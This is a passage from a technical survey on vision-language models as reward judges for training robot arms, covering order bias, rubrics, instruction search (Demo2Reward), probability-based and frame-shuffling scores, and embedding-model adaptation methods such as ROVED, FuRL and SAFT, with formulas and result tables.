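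For four Qwen models on seven datasets, reversing the list changed between 3.5% and 45% of the answers without averaging. Averaging reduced this share in all 28 combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.6. It raised accuracy in 24 combinations, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two, with an average gain of only about one percentage point.

The clearer of the two losses was on the satellite photographs, where Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.5%. Every photograph came with the same list of land types, so a preference for early positions was also a preference for certain land types, and averaging removed an advantage for some types that the model had been getting right. The loss may still be chance, since the uncertainty interval includes zero when it allows for differences between land types. A robot judge could similarly benefit from its bias if the program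 always showed the later frame second, but it would do badly on attempts that went backwards.

The cancellation is exact only if the bias is the same size whatever the images show, so in practice it is approximate. Scoring each option on its own would avoid order bias, but when Zhang tried this with the Qwen models, it was usually less accurate than averaging comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.2 points on most of the question-answering datasets. This fits the RL-VLM-F result, where training on comparisons produced better policies than training on direct scores.

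### Writing down the criteria

One can also try to make the model depend less on position by giving it explicit criteria, rather than correcting the bias afterwards. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this with a rubric, a written list of things to check. The program shows a model pairs of images where the better one is already known and asks it to write criteria that explain each preference. A separate query checks whether these criteria lead to the known answer. If they do not, the model revises them up to five times, and the program discards them if they still fail. A language model then merges the remaining criteria into a single rubric, which goes into the prompt for every later comparison.

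These experiments also used general images, not robots. The main test of order bias used pairs of computer-generated pictures that people had compared. Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with the human choice 84.5% of the time in the dataset's original order but only 49.9% when the order was swapped, a gap of 34.6 points. A rubric the model wrote without human examples reduced the gap only to 31.6 points. When the rubric-writing prompt included examples chosen by people, with reasons for each preference, the gap fell to 10.3 points. For the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap fell from 30.2 points to 27.8 with the first kind of rubric and 8.9 with the second.

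Most of the benefit came from the human examples. With them, Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy over both orders rose from 67.2% to 85.0%, while the unguided rubric raised it only to 70.2%. The examples came from the same benchmark's training data, so they may have taught the model those people's preferences as well as making it less sensitive to order. For a robot, the equivalent would be a few comparisons from the task itself, each with an explanation. A criterion such as "the middle drawer is open and the upper one is shut" might prevent some wrong-drawer errors, but only if the model can tell which drawer is which.

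### Searching for a better instruction

Demo2Reward, the method from Gumbsch and colleagues, searches automatically for the wording of a robot task that gives the fewest false positives. It uses between three and ten successful demonstrations, which robotics researchers often collect anyway to give a policy a starting point. The judge watches a short video and answers 1 if the robot has completed the task and 0 if not. The search works like this:

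1. A person marks, for each moment of each demonstration, whether the robot has completed the task yet.
2. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive moments. A 50-step demonstration gives 50 clips, most of which usually show an unfinished task.
3. The judge labels all the clips using the original instruction.
4. A second vision-language model receives the instruction, the error rates, one demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong. It then writes a new instruction.
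5. The judge labels all the clips again using the new wording, and the program keeps this wording if it scores better.
6. After 100 rounds, the search stops. The program runs ten searches and chooses the best instruction from all of them, which then stays fixed while the policy trains.

The score for an instruction $p$ is

$$\text{score}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the judge labels 0, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it labels 1. A perfect instruction scores 1.01. An instruction that makes the judge always answer 0 scores 1.00, the same as one that leads it to label every finished clip correctly but 1% of unfinished clips incorrectly. The search can get stuck on an instruction that always produces 0, so the program runs the search ten times.

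False positives are weighted heavily because of what happened in an experiment without the search. A policy was trained to put a nut on a peg, with the judge's answer as its reward at every step. Its predicted reward rose during training, but it never completed the task. Among the demonstration clips, the judge had labelled 5.3% of the unfinished ones as successes and only 0.6% of the finished ones. Although the false positive rate was low, the policy could get more reward from states the judge wrongly labelled as successes than from completing the task.

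The researchers report the judge's error rates on the demonstration clips for four tasks:

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | True positives before | True positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a can in a container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

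These rates are optimistic because they come from the same clips that guided the search. In the last row, the new instruction misses 93% of the finished clips but still led to a better policy than the original wording. Missing a success only withholds a reward that the robot can earn on another attempt, whereas a false positive rewards the wrong behaviour.

The new instructions describe what success looks like. The original instruction for the nut task was "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg". The new one describes the nut as a grey circular object and requires it to sit fully on a red peg with no visible gap. Another instruction calls a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceives it as red next to the gripper. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which is not part of the stated task. Policies trained with different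 instructions still reached similar success rates, but such odd wording may work only for the particular images used. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change after the demonstrations.

The researchers tested Demo2Reward on six simulated tasks, with three demonstrations for each. Four tasks came from Meta-World: putting a nut on a peg, closing a box, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, and pulling a box with a stick. The other two, the can and square nut tasks, came from RoboMimic, another collection of manipulation tasks. The policies started with help from the demonstrations and received a reward only at the end of each rollout. On the Meta-World tasks, the researchers compared Demo2Reward with the same judge using the original instruction, the trained judge RoboReward, and two methods that also use demonstrations: RoboCLIP, which compares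 videos as vectors, and GVL, which estimates progress from shuffled frames.

Averaged over ten random seeds, Demo2Reward did best of these methods on all four Meta-World tasks. Its success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than the judge's with the original instruction. Policies trained on the true reward peaked at around 60–80%, and Demo2Reward came close to them on the mug task. Among the other methods, only GVL and the judge with the original instruction solved any of the tasks, and both remained far below the policies trained on the true reward. Demo2Reward also beat the original instruction on the two RoboMimic tasks. With a second learning algorithm, it matched or beat the original instruction on the two Meta-World tasks tested, so the gains are not specific to one algorithm.

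The researchers also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations for the search and three random seeds. After about 100 rollouts, the success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written reward based on the gripper's position. This result is encouraging but covers only one task.

Demo2Reward uses only successful demonstrations, so its negative clips all show a robot partway through doing the right thing, and none shows a mistake such as opening the wrong drawer. An instruction can therefore produce no false positives in the search and still reward that mistake during training. Adding some labelled failures could fix this.

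### Reading the probability behind the answer

A yes-or-no answer hides how close the model was to giving the other one. *TOPReward* (2026) uses that hidden information as a score. Its prompt contains a video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing a given task, and asks whether the statement is true. Instead of waiting for a reply, the program reads the probability that the model's next word would be "True":

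$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to time } t,\ \text{prompt})$$

Repeating this for longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve. Suppose the probability is 0.01 when the gripper starts moving, 0.05 when it reaches the handle and 0.40 when the drawer is half open. If "False" is likelier each time, the model would ordinarily reply "False" at all three moments. The score, which is the logarithm of the probability, still rises from −4.6 to −3.0 to −0.9. This could help early in training, when direct scores are often all zero.

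The developers chose "True" because its probability separated successes from failures more clearly than the other words they tried. The prompt's format also matters. With open models, they scored the prompt without the usual chat formatting. Google's interface for Gemini requires that formatting, which may partly explain why the method worked less well with Gemini.

Reading an unchanged model's probabilities gives a finer scale but does not correct errors in how the model interprets the task. If the model assigns as much confidence to the wrong drawer as to the right one, as Robometer nearly did, its probabilities will contain the same error.

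### Shuffling the frames

The last method deals with models that judge progress by how much of the video has passed. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) found that simply giving a model the frames in order did not produce meaningful estimates of progress, possibly because the order itself acts as a clue. The paper's method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore shuffles the frames.

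The model first sees the opening frame as a reference for the start of the task. It then receives the other frames in random order and gives each a completion percentage, taking its earlier answers into account. The program puts the percentages back into the original order. If the robot drops a cup halfway through, the frame showing the cup on the table no longer appears next to the frames just before and after the drop, so the model has to judge it by its content. The prompt can also include frames from another rollout with known percentages.

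Shuffling the frames removes useful information along with the misleading clue. A half-open drawer looks much the same whether the robot is opening or closing it, and the model still can't detect an accident that leaves no trace in the sampled frames. The long prompt can also be a problem. Gumbsch and colleagues had to use a 32-billion-parameter model for GVL because smaller ones performed poorly, and they cut the input to ten frames from the demonstration and five from the policy's rollout.

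### What the extra queries cost

The methods differ in how many queries they need and when they need them:

| Method | Before policy training | During policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage prompting | None | Two queries per pair instead of one |
| Path sketches | None, but the camera's position must be known | No extra queries |
| Both orders | None | Twice as many queries per pair |
| Rubric from examples | At least ten queries per example pair, for five drafts and their checks | No extra queries, but a longer prompt |
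| Demo2Reward | About 15,000 judgements per search with three 50-step demonstrations | No extra queries |
| TOPReward | None | One query for each moment scored |
| GVL | None | One long query per video |

Each Demo2Reward search took 1.5 to 4 hours on one A100 GPU, and the ten searches can run in parallel. Training a Meta-World policy then took about 1.5 hours, the same as with the original instruction or the true reward. Training with GVL took 5 hours.

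Combining methods multiplies the number of queries. Asking in both orders with a two-stage prompt takes four queries per pair, so RL-VLM-F's budget of 20,000 pairs for the drawer task would need 80,000 queries. With a single-stage prompt and one order, the same number of queries would cover 80,000 different pairs. That could be better if the judge's errors are mostly random, and it would also train the reward model on more situations. But if the judge nearly always chooses by position, the additional pairs will add little except noise, and asking in both orders is probably worth the extra queries.

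## Adapting an embedding model with the robot's transitions and a few preference labels

An embedding model uses much less compute than a large generative model and scores an image in milliseconds, but its similarity scores are usually too coarse to train a robot arm. Researchers have therefore tried adapting embedding models to the robot's own camera images, using a little trusted feedback and the experience the robot collects anyway.

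### Where similarity goes wrong

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated Meta-World arm with image-text similarity as its only reward. With the instruction to open a door, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, and with the instruction to close a window, it came near the window. It never touched the handle in either task. An image of the gripper in the right place probably looks enough like an image of the finished task to earn a high score.

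Policies trained on similarity alone solved none of the ten tasks in the study. Policies trained on the sparse reward alone succeeded 37% of the time on average, but this fell to 28% when the researchers added similarity scores from LIV, an embedding model designed for robot control. They blame the difference between the images the embedding model learned from and those of the robot task. They call such rewards "fuzzy" because the scores roughly capture what the task is about but get the details wrong.

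### Cheap labels and expensive labels

The method ROVED uses an embedding model for most of the preference labels and saves the oracle for the doubtful ones. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, built it on top of PEBBLE, with LIV as the usual embedding model. The oracle can be a person or a large generative model. After some initial exploration, training goes through the following cycle:

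1. The policy operates the arm, and the program stores every transition along with its camera image.
2. Every 3,000 steps, the program draws 128 pairs of segments, each 50 steps long.
3. The embedding model scores every image in a segment against the task description. The program adds up the scores and labels the segment with the higher total as the better one.
4. A filter compares these labels with the reward model's own predictions. It keeps most labels, reverses a few and sets the doubtful ones aside.
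5. The oracle labels up to 32 of the pairs that the filter set aside.
6. The reward model trains on the kept, reversed and oracle labels. The embedding model trains on the oracle's labels and on stored transitions.
7. As in PEBBLE, the new reward model recomputes the stored rewards, and SAC updates the policy.

Suppose the images in one segment have an average similarity of 0.30 to the phrase "open a drawer", and those in another average 0.28. Over 50 steps the totals are 15 and 14, so the first segment is labeled as preferred. The label does not show how close the totals were, and a small but consistent error in the similarity scores can reverse it.

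### What the oracle's labels change

ROVED freezes both encoders of the embedding model and adds a small trainable network after each one. Each network has two layers, and the second reduces the vector to 64 numbers. If $F_L$ and $F_I$ are the frozen text and image encoders and $G_L$ and $G_I$ are the added networks, the adapted score for image $o_t$ and task description $l$ is

$$r_t = \cos\big(G_L(F_L(l)),\; G_I(F_I(o_t))\big)$$

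The added networks learn from the oracle's labels through the same Bradley–Terry loss that trains the reward model, with these scores in place of the rewards. If the oracle prefers the segment with the total of 14 in the example above, training raises the scores of the images in that segment and lowers those in the other. This also changes the labels the embedding model will later give to similar pairs.

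An oracle label in PEBBLE trains only the reward model, but in ROVED it also improves the embedding model, which supplies thousands of other labels. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) likewise uses a small number of human preferences to tune a vision encoder. It then builds the reward from the tuned encoder's vectors using optimal transport, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another.

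### What the unlabelled transitions add

When training starts, the robot has taken 6,000 steps, but the oracle has supplied only 250 preference labels. The transitions from those steps don't show which behaviour is better, but the program records the exact action the robot took in each one, so they can serve as training data without further labelling.

ROVED uses them through an inverse-dynamics loss. A small extra network $f$ receives the adapted vectors of two consecutive images and predicts the action $a_t$ that led from one to the other:

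$$L_{\text{inv}} = \big\lVert f\big(G_I(F_I(o_t)),\, G_I(F_I(o_{t+1}))\big) - a_t \big\rVert^2$$

If the true action is (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and the prediction is (0.3, 0, 0, 0), the loss is 0.04.

Consecutive images from a fixed camera are nearly identical, and an encoder trained mainly to match images with text may give them nearly identical vectors. The action can't be predicted from two identical vectors, so the action-prediction loss trains the added network to preserve small differences, such as a slight movement of the gripper towards the handle. The preference loss can then use those differences to separate good segments from bad ones.

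Transitions also continue to cover the robot's behaviour as the policy changes. Most early labels are for the behaviour of a poor policy, whose gripper rarely reaches the drawer. Once the policy improves, the camera shows scenes that few labels cover, but every step in those scenes adds a transition.

The inverse-dynamics loss trains only the image side. It does little to make the model represent objects the robot is not touching, because the gripper's movement is usually enough to predict the action. The added network can only bring out details that the frozen encoder has preserved. The loss also doesn't show whether the task is to open a drawer or shut it, so ROVED still needs the oracle to indicate which changes count as progress. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead replaces labels with known structure in the task.

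### Keep, flip or ask

In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed the filter for preference labels from error-prone people. It works because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. If a reward model has learned the general pattern and still assigns a label a very low probability, the label is probably wrong.

Let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the embedding model's answer. For a label that names one segment as better, the filter's measure of disagreement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is simply

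$$D = -\ln P$$

$D$ is 0.11 when the reward model assigns a label 90% probability, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

The lower threshold follows from an assumption about correct labels. Suppose their loss is never more than $\rho$, so the reward model gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, which means that

$$D_{\text{wrong}} \;\ge\; -\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \;\approx\; -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

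With $\rho = 0.2$, for example, every wrong label has a $D$ of at least 1.71. In practice, the program does not know which labels are correct, so it sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the last update. It also adds a margin, because the reward model's predictions become less reliable when the policy reaches new situations:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta\, s$$

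Here $s$ is the standard deviation of $D$ across the labels, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.21 to 2.21. The filter then keeps labels to which the reward model gives a probability above 0.04 at the start of training and above 0.11 at the end.

The upper threshold is fixed at $3\ln 10$, or about 6.9. Since $e^{-3\ln 10} = 10^{-3}$, the program flips a label only when the reward model gives it a probability below 0.001. At the end of training, the example works out as follows:

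| Probability the reward model gives the label | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 0.11 | The program keeps the label |
| Between 0.001 and 0.11 | The pair becomes a candidate for the oracle |
| Below 0.001 | The program flips the label |

Ghosh and colleagues call the middle group "uncertain", but in this example it contains pairs on which the two models' predictions strongly conflict. When the reward model gives a pair a probability of 0.5, favoring neither option, the program keeps the embedding model's label without querying the oracle. This makes sense when the embedding model is right more often than not, but it also keeps the embedding model's mistakes on those pairs.

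A reward model can quite easily reach the probability of 0.001 required to flip a label, even though that threshold sounds extremely cautious. The total rewards for the two segments have to differ by about 6.9, which over 50 steps is an average of 0.14 per step, and each reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. An overconfident reward model could therefore flip correct labels.

Even so, flipping helped in the original tests. Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press a button using labels of which 30% were wrong. The average success rate was 51.4% without flipping and 80.0% with it, although results varied widely across the five runs. However, the errors in that test were random, which is the easiest kind for such a filter to catch. An embedding model's errors tend to recur in similar scenes, and a reward model trained on enough of them will reproduce them. Its predictions will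 then agree with the wrong labels, so the filter will keep them.

Oracle labels are the only protection against the filter amplifying errors. When the researchers tested a 2025 version of the method without any oracle labels, filtering brought no significant improvement, and they concluded that it had amplified the errors.

### How many labels it takes

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight Meta-World tasks with five random seeds each. Six tasks involved opening or closing a door, a drawer or a window, and the other two involved pressing a button and sweeping a block into a hole. The oracle supplied 250 labels at the start and at most 32 in each later round. At that rate, a budget of 1,000 labels lasts at least 24 rounds, or 72,000 steps, and one of 5,000 lasts at least 149 rounds, or about 450,000 steps.

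ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many oracle labels on most tasks, and with an even smaller share on the harder ones. The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) gives the numbers for four of the tasks:

| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |
| Pressing a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 62.5% |
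| Closing a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

The reduction was about two-thirds for sweeping the block into the hole. At three to five seconds per comparison, a person would spend four to seven hours labelling for the drawer task with ROVED, and at least 20 hours with PEBBLE.

The label savings on the easy tasks partly reflect how well the robot performs them. With only 1,000 labels, PEBBLE also learned to close the door, but inefficiently, and it closed the window only after several attempts.

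Two other methods for reducing the number of labels, SURF and MRN, did somewhat better than PEBBLE when given ROVED's budget, but ROVED outperformed both on every task. SURF creates extra training pairs from existing ones, and MRN uses the policy's performance to adjust the reward model. LIV and DecisionNCE, another embedding model designed for robotics, achieved no meaningful success on their own.

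### Reusing an adapted model

The two networks that ROVED adds to the embedding model can also be a starting point for another task. Ghosh and colleagues adapted LIV to opening a door, then started training on the drawer task from the resulting weights. With 2,500 oracle labels for the new task, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 25,000. They also transferred a model from closing a window to opening it. Across the two transfers, ROVED needed at least 75% fewer labels.

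The 90% reduction in labels for the drawer task is relative to PEBBLE and excludes the labels already used for the door task. ROVED needed 5,000 labels for the drawer without transfer, so transfer itself halved that number. Transfer between opening and closing a window is harder in one respect, because the scenes look the same but progress runs in the opposite direction. The adapted image network can still help by representing small movements well, but the new labels have to reverse which movements count as good.

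### With Gemini as the oracle

Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the oracle with Gemini-1.5-Pro, a generative model from 2024, using the single images and two-stage prompt from RL-VLM-F. Because of the cost, they tried this on only some of the tasks. ROVED with 10,000 Gemini labels performed as well as or better than RL-VLM-F with 20,000.

A Gemini query took about 5 seconds and an embedding label less than 0.009 seconds. The paper describes this as a difference of over three orders of magnitude, but these figures give a ratio of about 560, which is slightly under three orders. A whole run speeds up by much less, because the remaining Gemini queries still take nearly all the time. If the program sent queries one after another, 20,000 of them would take almost 28 hours. Replacing half of them with embedding labels would save about 14 hours, since the 10,000 labels would take at most 90 seconds.

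### What happens without each part

To see which parts of ROVED matter, Ghosh and colleagues removed them one at a time:

- *Without adaptation*, the embedding model stayed fixed while the reward model learned from both kinds of labels. Success rose at first and later fell, which the researchers attribute to labels that fitted the task less and less well.
- *Without the inverse-dynamics loss*, the embedding model learned only from the oracle's preferences. Success again rose and then declined. The researchers' explanation is that the labels came from an earlier, weaker policy and did not prepare the model for what the improved policy did.
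- *Without the filter's selection*, the oracle labelled pairs chosen at random. The results were reasonable and could exceed PEBBLE's with the same number of labels, but they remained below those of the full method.

The rise and fall matters in practice because someone who stopped the experiment early would conclude that a fixed embedding model was good enough. It also supports the idea that unlabelled transitions help mainly by keeping the embedding model useful as the policy changes. The third result suggests that much of ROVED's advantage comes from combining easily obtained labels with adaptation, and that carefully choosing which questions to ask the oracle adds to it.

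Replacing LIV with DecisionNCE slightly improved the results on the sweeping task, so the method does not depend on one particular embedding model. The researchers also compared LIV's scores before and after adaptation on five expert rollouts of opening a door and five of closing a drawer. After adaptation, the scores were higher near the end of the rollouts and no longer dropped abruptly. Because all the rollouts succeeded, the comparison does not show whether the adapted model gives low scores to failures, such as when the gripper stops in the right place without touching the handle.

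### What the experiments leave out

All these results come from simulation, and in the main experiments the oracle was almost certainly a script that read the true reward, as it was when Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE. Ghosh and colleagues ran PEBBLE with up to 30,000 labels, depending on the task, and a person would have needed at least 25 hours to give that many for a single run. A person would also make some mistakes, from fatigue or from misreading a video, and ROVED has no filter for them because it treats the oracle's labels as correct.

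ROVED's reduction in labels also depends on knowing how many to collect. Before testing ROVED, the researchers ran PEBBLE with many label budgets to find the smallest one that gave a success rate above 50% on each task, and they set separate oracle budgets according to task difficulty. Repeating this search on a new task would take far more labels than ROVED saves, so someone training a robot would have to guess the budget or keep labelling until the policy worked.

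ROVED's policy used the simulator's exact state, as RL-VLM-F's did. ROVED's reward model also used the exact state, and only its embedding model used images.

### Learning from success instead of preferences

Fu and colleagues' own remedy for fuzzy rewards, FuRL, adapts LIV with the same kind of small networks but trains them on the sparse true reward instead of preferences. Their loss compares a better image $o^+$ with a worse image $o^-$:

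$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + 0.1\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better image scores at least 0.1 higher than the worse one. Otherwise it equals the shortfall, so scores of 0.30 and 0.25 give a loss of 0.05. Images from successful attempts count as better than images from failed ones. Within a successful attempt, an image counts as better than the one ten steps earlier.

These rules don't need anyone to provide labels, but they are crude. Successful and failed attempts begin with nearly identical images, yet the loss still enforces a gap between them. The rule about time also counts setbacks as progress, as do progress labels based on elapsed time. ROVED's oracle can compare two partial failures or recognise a setback, but someone has to provide those answers.

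The rules also require at least one success, but a misleading reward may prevent the robot from ever succeeding. Until the first success, FuRL therefore ranks failed images by how close their vectors are to the vector of a goal image. It also trains a second policy on the sparse reward alone, and the two policies take turns controlling the arm for 50 to 200 steps at a time. If the main policy gets stuck beside the door, the other can move the arm somewhere else. The policies stop alternating once the program has collected 2,500 images from successful attempts.

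The researchers tested FuRL on ten Meta-World tasks with the goal in a fixed position, using a million steps and five seeds for each. The success rates show how much each part contributed:

| Reward and exploration | Opening a door | Opening a drawer | Pushing a puck | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 50% | 20% | 0% | 37% |
| Sparse reward and unadapted LIV | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
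| The same, with the second policy | 80% | 40% | 0% | 54% |
| FuRL without the goal picture | 100% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| FuRL | 100% | 80% | 80% | 76% |

Adding the second policy to LIV raised the average success rate by 26 points, and adapting the embedding model with the goal picture raised it by another 22. Adaptation helped less when the goal moved between attempts, raising the average from 57.4% to 64.6%, and success at pushing the puck was only 6%. None of the methods, including FuRL, ever succeeded at inserting a peg or at picking up and placing a puck, both of which require the robot to grasp an object before moving it to the goal.

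FuRL also works with a general-purpose embedding model. With CLIP in place of LIV, average success rose from 38% to 70%. Like ROVED, though, it has been tested only in simulation, where the simulator provides the success signal automatically.

### Correcting the reward on a real arm

*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a reward model while a physical robot is learning. The method, ARHI, freezes the main part of a pretrained vision-language reward model and updates a small number of weights. A person watches and occasionally intervenes, and the system turns these interventions into dense signals for training both the reward model and the policy.

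In a related patent application, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how to get many training examples from a single intervention. The system records when a person gives feedback and labels the steps that led up to it. If someone objects when the gripper slips off a handle, for example, the steps just before the slip can also receive a lower reward. Depending on how far back the labels go, this may penalize steps that were good.

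Across six tasks on a real arm, ARHI required 28.0% less human effort than strong competing methods. Its performance also fell by 47.6% less when conditions changed after training, so a drop of 20 percentage points would shrink to about 10.5. ROVED's 50–80% saving in labels is much larger, but it counts answers to a simulator's queries, while ARHI's 28.0% concerns the work of a person supervising a physical robot.

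## Adapting a model with known structure and no labels

A pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as far from upright as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so a reward for balancing it should be the same for both. An embedding model may still give the two images quite different scores. Detecting this error requires no preference labels, because the symmetry of the task implies that the scores should match. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, released by a group at ETH Zürich in August 2026, introduces Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning (SAFT), which uses known structure such as this symmetry to correct an embedding model while the policy trains.

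### How SAFT changes the model

SAFT uses ordinary image-text similarity as its reward. It freezes the embedding model, which has 86 million weights, and adds a LoRA adapter of about 180,000 weights to the image encoder. After the policy collects each batch of experience, SAFT computes one of two losses and updates the adapter once. The paper calls each batch a rollout, even when it covers only part of an attempt. The policy learns through PPO, which trains only on fresh experience, so outdated rewards don't accumulate in a buffer as they would with SAC.

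The contrastive augmentation loss (CAL) is for tasks with a known symmetry. For each image $o$, the program makes altered views $o^+$ that should earn the same reward, such as a mirror image, and finds contrasting images $o^-$ that should earn a different one, such as the scene upside down. With $r$ as the reward and std as the standard deviation, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CAL}} = \beta\,\text{std}\big(r(o), r(o^+_1),\dots,r(o^+_p)\big) - (1-\beta)\,\text{std}\big(r(o), r(o^-_1),\dots,r(o^-_n)\big)$$

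The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. Suppose an image of a leaning pole scores 0.30, its mirror image 0.10 and the upside-down view 0.28. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so the loss is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.045. If the mirror image's score rises to 0.20 and the upside-down view's score drops to 0.18, the loss falls to 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.06 = −0.005. Without the subtracted term, the model could reach the minimum by giving every image the same score.

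The formula separates the contrasting image from the original without specifying which should score higher. If the upside-down view had started at 0.32 instead of 0.28, the same loss would have favoured raising its score further. CAL therefore strengthens the model's existing ordering, even when that ordering is wrong.

Reward Lipschitz regularization (RLR) is for tasks where nearby states deserve similar rewards. It takes a window of $W$ consecutive moments and divides each reward by the window's mean reward, giving $\tilde r_i$. It also divides each number in the simulator's state by that number's mean, giving $\tilde s_i$. The loss then compares every pair of moments:

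$$L_{\text{RLR}} = \sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{\lVert\tilde r_i-\tilde r_j\rVert}{\lVert\tilde s_i-\tilde s_j\rVert+\epsilon}-1\right)^2$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a car is at position 0.9 and then 1.1, and the rewards are 0.27 and 0.33. Dividing the positions and the rewards by their means makes both gaps 0.2, so the ratio is 1 and the loss is almost zero. If the rewards were 0.20 and 0.40, the ratio would be 3.3 and each term would add about 5.4. If both rewards were 0.30, the ratio would be 0 and each term would add 1, so the loss penalises flat stretches as well as spikes.

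RLR also ignores which of two rewards is higher, so swapping the rewards 0.27 and 0.33 leaves the loss unchanged. In addition, a velocity that changes sign may average close to zero, and dividing the velocity by that average makes it so large that it dominates the distance between states.

### Matching the loss to the task

Each of the four simulated tasks had a loss chosen by hand. CartPole involves balancing a pole, and MountainCar involves driving a car up a hill to a flag. In Reach, a Franka arm moves its gripper to a target. In ReposeCube, a robot hand turns a cube until a particular side faces up, and each action consists of 16 numbers.

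| Task | Loss | Views that should earn equal reward | Contrasting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | CAL | Mirrored left to right | Upside down |
| MountainCar | RLR, 500-step window | None | None |
| Reach | CAL | Rotated by 10 to 40 degrees either way | Another moment in the same batch |
| ReposeCube | CAL | Rotated by 10 to 30 degrees either way | The cube from the opposite side |

MountainCar has no useful symmetry, because the reward depends on how far right the car is, so mirroring its position would change the reward. In Reach, two gripper positions on opposite sides of the target can be far apart yet deserve the same reward, which violates RLR's assumption. CartPole suits both losses, and CAL did better than RLR there in a two-seed comparison. Combining them brought no further gain.

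Imposing a symmetry that the task lacks would teach the model a wrong reward. Suppose the task is to push a block to the left, and someone tells the program that mirrored images are equivalent. If success on the left deserves 1 and the mirrored failure deserves 0, a reward that treats them alike can do no better than give both 0.5. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*. Imposing a symmetry amounts to replacing each reward with its average over all mirrored or rotated versions of the situation. An error of at most $\delta$ in the reward can shift the estimated value of an action by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 50, half the largest return possible when each reward is at most 1. The error can also spread to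 states where the symmetry holds, because their values depend on what happens later.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) shows how much a wrong symmetry assumption can hurt learning. The simulator flipped a robot's camera image at random at every step, although the correct action stayed the same. A policy whose network treated a flipped image as a flipped situation barely learned, while one with an ordinary network still learned something useful. SAFT adds a loss instead of building the symmetry into the network, so a wrong assumption may do less harm. But in a separate image task, training an ordinary network on rotated copies also reduced its accuracy when rotation changed the correct answer.

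An imperfect symmetry is less dangerous than a false one. Rotating a picture matches rotating the objects only if the camera looks straight down, as it does in SAFT's Reach task. With a tilted camera, the rotated pictures don't resemble anything the robot will see, so they don't contradict any correct answer. In the same experiments, rotation symmetry still helped the robot learn from a tilted camera, although performance fell as the camera dropped towards the table.

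### What SAFT improved

With five random seeds per task, policies trained with SAFT learned faster than those trained on the unadapted similarity reward in all four environments. On tasks where the unadapted reward produced worse policies than the true reward, SAFT often also improved final performance. It outperformed goal-baseline regularization too, a method from Rocamonde and colleagues that compares the goal description with a neutral one, such as "pole and cart", and reduces the influence of the parts of the image vector unrelated to the difference.

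The evaluation also included EPIC distance, where lower means closer to the true reward, and the number of preference labels a rival method needed to match SAFT. The correlations below follow from the EPIC formula.

| Task | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after | Correlation before and after | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 5,608 |
| MountainCar | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 670 |
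| Reach | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.76 to 0.80 | 13,516 |
| ReposeCube | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 8,755 |

The distance fell by 35% on CartPole but only by about 9% on Reach and 12% on ReposeCube, the two robot tasks. CartPole's remaining distance may be partly due to the true reward it is measured against, which the paper gives as a penalty on how fast the pole is turning. A single image cannot show that speed.

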